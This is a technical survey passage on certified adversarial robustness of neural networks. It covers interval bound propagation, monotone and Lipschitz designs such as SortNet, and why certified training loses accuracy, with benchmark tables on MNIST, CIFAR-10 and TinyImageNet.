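Some pair of monotone functions always attains the bound. Let V(x) be the total variation of f between l and x. Then (V + f)/2 and (V − f)/2 are both non-decreasing, and their difference is f. In the example, V(x) = x, which gives the second row of the table. This split is exact on [0, 1] and on [1, 2], where f is monotone. The first split gives [−1, 2] on [1, 2], where the true range is [0, 1].

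For several inputs, the theorem uses the largest variation along any sequence of points in which no input decreases. For max(x, y) on the unit square, this variation is 1, equal to the width of the true range. The bound therefore allows an exact enclosure, but the monotone functions that attain it need not be sign-constrained networks. Subtracting one sign-constrained network from another creates no kinks in new directions, so without gates the architecture can only approximate max(x, y).

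In a maxout network, each gate outputs the maximum of several affine functions. Bakaev and colleagues note that subtracting one monotone maxout network from another can reproduce any such network, and neither of the two has to be larger than the original. This does not hold for ReLU networks.

### Measurements on small regression tasks

Fingerhut and colleagues trained subnetworks with 32 neurons per hidden layer, using ReLU(v), min(v, 0) and tanh as activations. One task was to fit sin x + 0.3 sin 3x + 0.05x on [−3, 3]. They compared the enclosures with those of CROWN, which propagates linear bounds as DeepPoly does, and α-CROWN, which also optimises the slopes of these bounds. The last three columns give each enclosure's width on the mixed-monotone networks, divided by the width of the sampled range, for input intervals of radius 0.05. The accuracies (R²) come from separate training runs.

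| Layers | R², unconstrained network | R², mixed-monotone | Two passes | CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.984 | 0.986 | 3.58 | 1.07 | 1.001 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 2.00 | 1.12 | 1.004 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.002 |
| 6 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.07 | 1.18 | 1.002 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.002 |

With eight layers, the enclosure is 5.1% wider than α-CROWN's but takes 0.21 milliseconds to compute instead of 4.3 seconds. With two layers, it is more than three times as wide as CROWN's.

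These networks were trained without a penalty on enclosure width. Since the width is a simple function of the weights, training can penalise it directly. For three-layer networks on the same task, a moderate penalty reduced the ratio from 1.82 to 1.004, and R² rose from 0.985 to 0.988. The true range is never wider than the total variation, so these enclosures are within 0.5% of the lower bound. A penalty 20 times stronger reduced R² to 0.939, because an enclosure that is already tight can only shrink if the function varies less.

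The widths are nearly exact partly because of the task. The target function has six turning points on an interval of length 6, so at most about one in ten test intervals of width 0.1 contains a turning point. On the rest, the function is monotone and its total variation equals its range. The loss of accuracy is also larger than it looks, because with four layers the unexplained share of the variance rose about fiftyfold, from 0.02% to about 1%.

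The differences were small on two simulated physical systems. R² fell from 0.994 to 0.988 with three layers for a pendulum, and from 0.9997 to 0.9993 for a pair of connected water tanks. The largest test had 100 inputs, only two of which entered the target function non-linearly, and the enclosures were 17% wider than the sampled range. All the tasks were regression, so it is unknown how much accuracy an image classifier would lose.

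### Signs in recurrent networks

Sign constraints matter even more when a network applies the same step many times, because small losses of precision in the bounds can compound. A recurrent layer, for example, repeatedly updates its state as hₜ = Thₜ₋₁ + uₜ. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, prove that if all entries of T are non-negative, repeating the best interval step gives the smallest box containing every reachable state, given intervals for T and uₜ. Mamba, which reads long sequences with a fixed-size state, has such a recurrence.

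With mixed signs, the bounds can diverge while the true state stays bounded. One of their examples uses

T = 0.6 · [[1, 1], [−1, 1]],

which rotates the state by 45° and shrinks its length to about 85%. IBP uses |T|, whose rows sum to 1.2. Its box therefore grows by about 20% per step.

The result covers only the recurrence. IBP still loses precision when it computes the intervals for T and uₜ from the input, and Xie and Alanwar found that this loss is large in models trained in the ordinary way. They also trained small models to have good certificates for contexts of unlimited length. A simpler gated model kept more than 80% accuracy on every run, but Mamba fell below 78% on two of three runs.

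### Lipschitz networks fail on the maximum too

Another approach limits how fast the output can change. A network is 1-Lipschitz in the maximum norm if changing every input by at most ε changes every output by at most ε. Such a classifier is robust at radius ε whenever its highest score exceeds the next highest by more than 2ε, so one forward pass can certify an image. The standard design makes each layer 1-Lipschitz by requiring that the absolute values of the weights into each neuron sum to at most 1 and that the activation's slopes lie between −1 and 1.

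Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, prove that these standard Lipschitz networks cannot approximate the maximum of d ≥ 2 numbers. Here is a short argument for the maximum:

1. Start with all inputs at 0 and raise one of them to 1. A neuron's input in the first layer changes by the corresponding weight. Over all d choices of the raised input, the absolute changes add up to at most 1.
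2. The activation can't enlarge any of these changes. A neuron in the next layer combines them with absolute weights that sum to at most 1, so its own changes also add up to at most 1. The same holds for the output.
3. For the maximum, each of the d changes is 1. If a network is within e of the maximum everywhere, each of its changes is at least 1 − 2e. So d(1 − 2e) ≤ 1, which gives e ≥ 1/2 − 1/(2d).

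The constant function 1/2 has an error of 1/2, so for large d the best standard Lipschitz network is barely better than a constant. For d = 2 the bound is 1/4, and (x + y)/2 + 1/4 again attains it. Zhang and colleagues prove the same bound for the k-th largest of d numbers, for every k.

Classifiers have the same problem. Suppose the inputs are black-and-white images with d pixels, and the label is 1 if any pixel is white. Any two different images differ by 1 in some pixel, so a 1-Lipschitz classifier based on the nearest image certifies every image at radius 1/2. Standard Lipschitz networks can't certify all the images at a radius above 1/(2d), which is 1/1568 for 784 pixels. The same limit holds for every non-constant label that depends only on the number of white pixels.

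The limit comes from the affine maps, which must divide a total weight of 1 among all inputs. Earlier work attributed it to the activation functions, since ReLU is flat on one side and so weakens the signal, but the theorem also covers activations such as |v|, which have slope 1 or −1 everywhere.

### Sorting and distance neurons

If every number in a list changes by at most ε, the k-th largest also changes by at most ε. Networks can therefore use such order statistics as building blocks without losing the Lipschitz property, and this removes the limit. Three designs do so:

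- GroupSort layers divide their inputs into groups and sort each group. The usual version, MaxMin, sorts pairs.
- In an ℓ∞-distance net, each neuron outputs the largest distance |xᵢ − wᵢ| over all inputs, plus a bias. If every wᵢ is −c and the bias is −c, this equals the largest xᵢ, as long as no input is below −c.
- SortNet, which Zhang and colleagues introduce, includes both as special cases. Each neuron shifts its inputs, applies an activation, sorts the results and takes a weighted sum.

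Two layers of ℓ∞-distance neurons can compute any order statistic on a bounded domain. MaxMin networks need more than log₂ d layers to do the same for d inputs, because each layer compares only pairs. For 784 pixels they need at least 11 layers, and earlier work had used at most four. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, certified accuracy was 2% for a MaxMin network and 93.2% for an ℓ∞-distance net.

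Sorting thousands of values in every neuron would make training slow. SortNet avoids this by giving the i-th largest value the weight (1 − ρ)ρⁱ⁻¹. For non-negative values, the weighted sum then equals the average maximum after dropping each value with probability ρ, so training can drop values at random and take the maximum instead of sorting. For example, with ρ = 1/2 and the values 3 and 1, the weighted sum is 3/2 + 1/4 = 7/4. Random dropping gives 3 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which also averages 7/4.

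A Lipschitz bound is usually wider than the true range, since it allows the output to rise or fall by ε regardless of the function. For max(x, y), the bound is exact on every square, because the function rises by exactly ε from the centre to the top-right corner and falls by exactly ε from the centre to the bottom-left corner. For a constant function, the bound still allows a change of ε in each direction, although the true range is a single value.

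### How the designs compare

| Design | What the bounds capture exactly | What it gives up | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights with ReLU | The range on every box | All but some convex monotone functions | None for verification |
| Non-negative weights with min and max gates | The range on every box | Functions that are not monotone | None for verification |
| Difference of two monotone networks | The range of each part | Exactness wherever the function turns | Regression with 100 inputs |
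| SortNet | The Lipschitz limit of 1 | Standard affine layers, including convolutions | Images with 1,000 classes |

The first two rows have no tests because, as far as Fingerhut and colleagues know, nobody had used enforced monotonicity for verification before them. Among these designs, only the Lipschitz networks have competed with ordinary ReLU networks on standard image benchmarks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) compare SortNet's 2022 results with those of AD-CERT, their own training method for ReLU networks, in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. The table gives the percentage of unperturbed images that each classifies correctly and the percentage that each classifies correctly with certified robustness.

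| Dataset and radius | SortNet, clean | SortNet, certified | AD-CERT, clean | AD-CERT, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits), 0.1 | 99.01 | 98.14 | 99.25 | 98.53 |
| MNIST (digits), 0.3 | 98.46 | 93.40 | 98.85 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos), 2/255 | 67.72 | 56.94 | 79.21 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos), 8/255 | 54.84 | 40.39 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | 25.69 | 18.18 | 40.06 | 28.19 |

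SortNet leads only on CIFAR-10 at the larger radius, where it is ahead by 4.5 points and also has higher clean accuracy. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that additional training images from a generative model raised its certified accuracy in this setting to 41.78%. SortNet is also much faster to certify. Zhang and colleagues needed 8 seconds for the whole test set, while *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports verification times of up to almost eight hours for ReLU networks at the same radius.

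De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations in this setting. The theorems on exact encodings don't establish this, because they apply equally at radius 2/255, where ReLU networks lead by 8 points.

On a 1,000-class version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 pixel images, SortNet with a small ordinary network on top certified 9.54% of images at radius 1/255. De Palma's ReLU networks reached 14.12%.

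Much larger Lipschitz networks exist for Euclidean perturbations. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales them to billions of parameters and certifies Euclidean balls with radii up to 108/255, or about 0.42. The corners of a box of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image are at a Euclidean distance of 1.74 from its centre, far outside such a ball. The impossibility results of Zhang and colleagues don't apply to the Euclidean norm, and when they wrote, it was still unknown whether MaxMin networks can approximate every function that is 1-Lipschitz in that norm.

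## Certified training: how far limited expressivity explains lost accuracy

Most certified networks are ordinary ReLU networks that have usable bounds because training optimised both the bounds and accuracy. They misclassify far more unperturbed images than normally trained networks. This may be because too few functions have encodings with tight bounds. It may also be that good encodings exist but training fails to find them, or that tight bounds restrict the weights so much that a network of practical size fits its data poorly.

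### Training on a bound

Training lowers a loss that depends on differences between class scores. With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^d), where d is the wrong class's score minus the right one's. For robustness at radius ε, the loss should use the largest d on the box of radius ε around each image, but finding this maximum is the verification problem.

Adversarial training runs an attack on the image and uses the largest d that the attack finds. *Certified training* uses an upper bound on d from a relaxation. Suppose the true maximum is −1, an attack finds −1.5 and IBP gives 2. The exact worst-case loss is 0.31, the adversarial loss is 0.20, and the certified loss is 2.13. Training can reduce the certified loss by changing the function so that d varies less over the box, or by moving to weights that encode a similar function with tighter bounds.

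The best current methods combine an attack with IBP. SABR applies IBP to a smaller box around the attacked image, MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the adversarial and certified losses, and CC-IBP averages the two values of d before it computes the loss. The results are not valid bounds on the worst-case loss. This is harmless because a branch-and-bound verifier checks the finished network, and *certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. The relaxation used in training therefore affects which network training finds, but it doesn't limit what the verifier can prove about that network.

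### The size of the gap

The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly and the percentage certified for the usual benchmark network, which has seven layers and about 17 million weights. The second and last rows come from De Palma. The others come from *CTBENCH*, in which Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) tuned all methods on the same network and checked them with the same verifier.

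| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.27 / – | 91.27 / – | 47.96 / – |
| Adversarial | 88.23 / 1.2 | 78.16 / 0.0 | 47.18 / 17.4 |
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-IBP with distillation | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |

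The certified figures for adversarial training cover only the first 500 test images. In each setting, the certified accuracy of AD-CERT, the method compared with SortNet earlier, is 0.6 to 0.8 points higher than that of the last row, but its clean accuracy is lower.

Relaxations can't account for the whole loss of clean accuracy, because adversarial training also lowers it without using them. At 8/255, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about 13 points, and the best certified network loses another 23. At 2/255, the corresponding losses are about 3 and 7 points. The adversarially trained networks withstand a strong attack on 73%, 42% and 34% of images, which is 7 to 9 points more than the certified accuracies in the last row. These networks may be less robust than that, since an attack can miss errors.

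Published figures also tend to be too high. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test set. When Kaulen et al. tuned on separate validation images instead, every method's trade-off between clean and certified accuracy got worse in both CIFAR-10 settings.

### Exact bounds and correct classifications

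Baader and colleagues suggest that tighter relaxations would give better networks if training could overcome the harder optimisation. They also see a severe limit on expressivity in the fact that single-neuron relaxations fail on max(x, y). But a classifier only needs the correct sign on the boxes around its images.

The difference matters even for the maximum. Suppose the label is 1 if max(x, y) > 1/2 and −1 otherwise. The classifier

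ReLU(x − 1/2) + ReLU(y − 1/2) − δ

has no negative weights, so even IBP is exact for it on every box. It is negative when both inputs are at most 1/2 and positive when either exceeds 1/2 + δ. It can therefore be wrong only in a strip of width δ, which can be as narrow as one likes. Two neurons are thus enough to classify by the maximum.

When a gap separates the regions to be certified, the universal approximation theorem rules out the exactness theorems as an explanation for the lost accuracy. A limit on what networks of a given size can express could explain it, but none of the theorems measures such a limit for image classifiers.

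### Why tighter relaxations train worse

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that tighter relaxations gave worse networks, although they should give better ones if the choice of relaxation restricted training only through expressivity. They trained the same digit classifier with five relaxations at ε = 0.3. They measured tightness on one ordinarily trained network by plotting the share of images each relaxation certified at each radius and computing the area under the curve.

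| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP bounds only | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 |
| DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2 |

(DeepZ bounds an unstable ReLU by two parallel lines. CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the hidden neurons and DeepPoly's lines for the output.)

The comparison between IBP and hBox is the most informative. hBox treats affine maps and stable neurons exactly and replaces only unstable neurons with intervals, so it is strictly tighter than IBP. With the same weights, hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that the best weights for hBox must be at least as good as the best weights for IBP. Training with hBox nevertheless gave a worse network, which limited expressivity can't explain.

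The theorem concerns the best result on a fixed set of images, so overfitting could in principle cause worse results on new ones. This is unlikely, because hBox also does worse than IBP on a network with only about 5,000 weights. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports 57.9% certified accuracy for hBox and 77.2% for IBP on that network at the same radius, with one verifier for both.

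Jovanović and colleagues attribute the paradox to two properties of the loss. For some relaxations it is discontinuous in the weights, and for some it is *sensitive*, which means that it bends sharply when the weights change slightly. hBox, CROWN-IBP and DeepPoly are all discontinuous. Balauca and colleagues illustrate this with the network 1 + ReLU(x + w), where x lies in [−1, 1] and w is a trainable bias. Its true minimum is 1 for every w up to 1. In practice, DeepPoly gives the neuron's lower line whichever slope, 0 or 1, leaves less area between the two bounds:

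- If w is just below 0, it chooses slope 0, and the lower bound is 1, which is exact.
- If w is just above 0, it chooses slope 1. The line x + w falls to w − 1 at x = −1, so the lower bound is w, which is close to 0.

The bound therefore jumps by 1 as w passes 0. A gradient gives only the slope on one side of the jump, so it does not reflect the jump itself. IBP's lower bound, 1 + ReLU(w − 1), is continuous and, in this case, exact.

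Jovanović and colleagues also modified the relaxations to repair these properties one at a time. Improving one property often made another worse.

### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the optimiser. They added Gaussian noise to all the weights and minimised the loss averaged over that noise, which turns jumps in the loss into slopes. They proved that the averaged loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable, provided the original loss doesn't grow too fast.

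Computing the average exactly is infeasible, so they use two approximations. PGPE adds each noise sample to the weights, subtracts it from them, and compares the two losses. It uses 128 such pairs per step and needs no gradients. RGS averages the ordinary gradients at two noisy copies of the weights, which makes it up to 40 times faster. On digits at ε = 0.1, a three-layer network reached these certified accuracies:

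| Relaxation | Ordinary gradients | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23 | 87.02 | 90.46 |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76 | 90.23 | 90.71 |
| DeepPoly | 90.04 | 91.53 | 91.88 |

With smoothing, tighter relaxations rank higher. This supports the optimisation account, though part of the reversal occurs because IBP gets worse with smoothing. The best smoothed result is only 0.65 points above the best unsmoothed one. The PGPE runs started from adversarially trained weights, so comparing them with one another is safer than comparing them with the ordinary runs.

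RGS made it possible to train a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.92 | 45.36 |
| MTL-IBP | 67.03 | 53.81 |
| DeepPoly, ordinary gradients | 65.43 | 53.16 |
| DeepPoly, RGS | 67.88 | 54.91 |

In a version with 1.25 million weights, the lead over MTL-IBP grew to 3 points (59.34% against 56.36%). The seven-layer benchmark network was too computationally demanding to train this way.

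DeepPoly beats IBP by almost 8 points here without any smoothing, so the paradox does not hold for every network. Smoothing adds less than 2 points. It's unclear why RGS helps, because a jump in the loss doesn't affect any single gradient, so averaging gradients can't capture it. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS doesn't recover the gradient of the smoothed loss when the original loss is discontinuous. Its gains may come from reducing sensitivity instead.

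At 8/255, the five-layer network trained from scratch with DeepPoly and RGS certified 25.25% of images, compared with 29.12% for IBP. When Balauca and colleagues started from the IBP-trained weights instead, training with DeepPoly and RGS reached 29.25%. A better network of the same shape therefore existed, but training from scratch didn't produce it. Balauca and colleagues suggest that at large radii, DeepPoly doesn't push the network hard enough towards weights that are easy to verify, so too many neurons remain unstable.

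### What tight interval bounds demand of the weights

IBP does push the weights in this direction, at a price that Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure. They start with linear networks, which have no ReLUs. Let x and y lie in [−1, 1], and let the first layer compute p = 2x + y and q = x + 2y. IBP gives [−3, 3] for both. The next layer might compute:

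- (p + q)/3, which equals x + y. IBP gives [−2, 2], which is exact.
- p − q, which equals x − y. IBP gives [−6, 6], although the true range is again [−2, 2].

In p − q, the input x contributes 2x through p and −x through q. These contributions partly cancel, but IBP adds their widths. For a two-layer linear network, IBP is exact on every box if and only if, for each input and each output, no two paths between them have opposite signs. The *propagation tightness* is the true width divided by the IBP width, so it is 1 for x + y and 1/3 for x − y.

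If no weight is 0, this condition is very restrictive. In a network with d inputs and d outputs, the signs of 2d − 1 of the d² effects of inputs on outputs determine the rest. With ten inputs and ten outputs, that leaves 19 free signs out of 100. For example, a network without zero weights can't compute both x + y and x − y with exact bounds. Zero weights relax the restriction, since a first layer that passes on x and y separately makes the bounds on both outputs exact. The network needs enough neurons to keep the inputs separate.

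For a ReLU network, the same ratio applies in a small neighbourhood of an image, where no neuron switches between on and off. Mao and colleagues report these values for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 in their tightness study. IBP-R is adversarial training with a weak penalty based on IBP bounds. Its accuracies come from earlier work.

| Training | Radius | Tightness | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
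|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2 | – |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

Clean accuracy falls as tightness rises at both radii. At 2/255, certified accuracy also falls, and the network with the highest certified accuracy has IBP bounds about 30 times too wide. The verifier uses tighter relaxations and branch and bound, so it doesn't need nearly exact interval bounds at this radius. At 8/255, the two networks with nearly exact bounds have the highest certified accuracy.

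A correlation across methods could have other causes, but the same pattern appears within SABR, where a single setting controls the size of the box given to IBP. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, shrinking the box lowered tightness and raised both standard and certified accuracy, until tightness fell below about 0.5 and certified accuracy began to drop.

In randomly initialised linear networks, expected tightness falls with the square root of the width but exponentially with depth. When the same group trained networks with 3 to 13 layers using IBP, certified accuracy on the *training* images peaked at seven layers. It kept rising with width, up to 16 times the standard width, though by less each time. Because this accuracy was measured on the training images, poor generalisation alone doesn't explain why narrower networks did worse.

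This regularisation limits the expressivity of networks of a fixed size. Requiring tight interval bounds reduces the set of functions that networks of a given shape can compute, although much larger networks could approximate the excluded functions with equally tight bounds. The weight conditions apply to IBP, so they don't show that other relaxations require the same loss of expressivity.

### Better networks from the same relaxation

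Mao and colleagues corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation (a layer that rescales activations) and strengthened the penalty on large weights to reduce overfitting. These changes raised certified accuracy in most settings and for almost every method. Expressivity was therefore not the binding limit in those settings, since better training could not improve the result if a given network and relaxation had already reached that limit. The lead of recent methods also shrank at large radii. On digits at ε = 0.3, IBP left 8.2% more images uncertified than the best newer method in the previously published figures, but 2.5% more in the figures from Mao and colleagues.

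Their comparison of IBP with CROWN-IBP suggests that the best relaxation depends on the radius. CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy was 1.1 points higher than IBP's at 2/255 and 2.3 points higher on TinyImageNet, but 2.7 points lower at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they searched for good settings automatically. CROWN-IBP training usually moves from CROWN-IBP's bounds to IBP's. On CIFAR-10, keeping more weight on CROWN-IBP's bounds worked best at 2/255, while ending with almost pure IBP worked best at 8/255.

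The search covered all the main settings at once, with 300 trials per method and benchmark. MTL-IBP gained about 2 points over earlier results in both clean and certified accuracy on TinyImageNet. At 8/255, plain IBP was still among the best methods when clean accuracy had priority, and certified accuracy was often no better than in published results.

Distillation gives the clearest evidence that better weights were available. De Palma first trains a teacher network adversarially. The student has the same architecture and learns with CC-IBP, plus a penalty on the distance between its last hidden layer and the teacher's. The penalty combines the student's values at an attacked image with their IBP bounds, in the same proportion as the main loss. The effects, averaged over six runs, were:

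| Setting | Clean accuracy, without → with distillation | Certified accuracy, without → with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 → 81.59 | 63.51 → 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 → 55.18 | 34.89 → 35.05 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 → 43.86 | 26.45 → 27.61 |

All the gains except certified accuracy at 8/255 were statistically significant. The teacher at 2/255 could be certified on only 1.2% of images, compared with 64.4% for the student, so it can't be passing on tight bounds. Instead, it helps the student learn better features that also allow tight bounds. A teacher trained without attacks worked less well.

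The earlier students had therefore not reached the limit of their architecture and relaxation. These are test accuracies, so distillation may improve generalisation as well as optimisation, but a shortfall in either is not a limit on expressivity. The remaining gap to the teacher could still come from limited expressivity.

At 8/255, by contrast, neither newer losses nor distillation raised certified accuracy much above 35%. Higher accuracy is possible on these images, since SortNet certifies over 40% of them. A size-dependent limit on ReLU networks is most plausible at this radius, but the experiment that started from IBP weights shows that training can also fail to find good networks here.

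### An experiment that could separate the causes

In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations*, Mao and colleagues propose certified training with multi-neuron relaxations instead of the single-neuron relaxations that existing methods use, but they leave practical algorithms to future work. Nobody appears to have trained a network this way yet. It is worth trying because one joint hull per layer can express every convex function.

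PGPE could make training with joint constraints possible for small networks, because it needs only a bound's value, not its gradient. Balauca and colleagues mention this option but don't test it. They did train a network of about 1,100 weights with α-CROWN, which is tighter than DeepPoly. Its certified accuracy on digits was 85.15%, compared with 85.00% using DeepPoly, so the tighter relaxation made little difference. Even with DeepPoly, a PGPE run on their three-layer digit network took about 300 GPU hours, and joint constraints would take longer.

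Better results from multi-neuron training alone would not show that expressivity had been the problem, since the new loss might also be easier to optimise. A sharper test would use labels for which a good solution is known to exist:

1. Take a network whose predictions a given relaxation certifies on nearly all boxes in a large set, and label the boxes with its outputs.
2. Train new networks of the same shape on these labels, with the same relaxation. Weights that certify nearly every box exist by construction, so any shortfall on the *training* boxes is a failure of optimisation.
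3. Once an optimiser reliably finds such weights, use it on labels from an adversarially trained network of the same shape, keeping only boxes on which an exact verifier confirms that the labels are constant.

If training still falls short in the third step, and the shortfall shrinks with wider networks or joint constraints, limited expressivity at that size would be the best explanation. Certification and comparison should use the training relaxation alone, because branch and bound can hide loose bounds. The networks would have to be small enough for exact verification. De Palma's distillation resembles the third step, but it evaluates networks on test images with a branch-and-bound verifier, and it has no planted solution to show how well the optimiser works.
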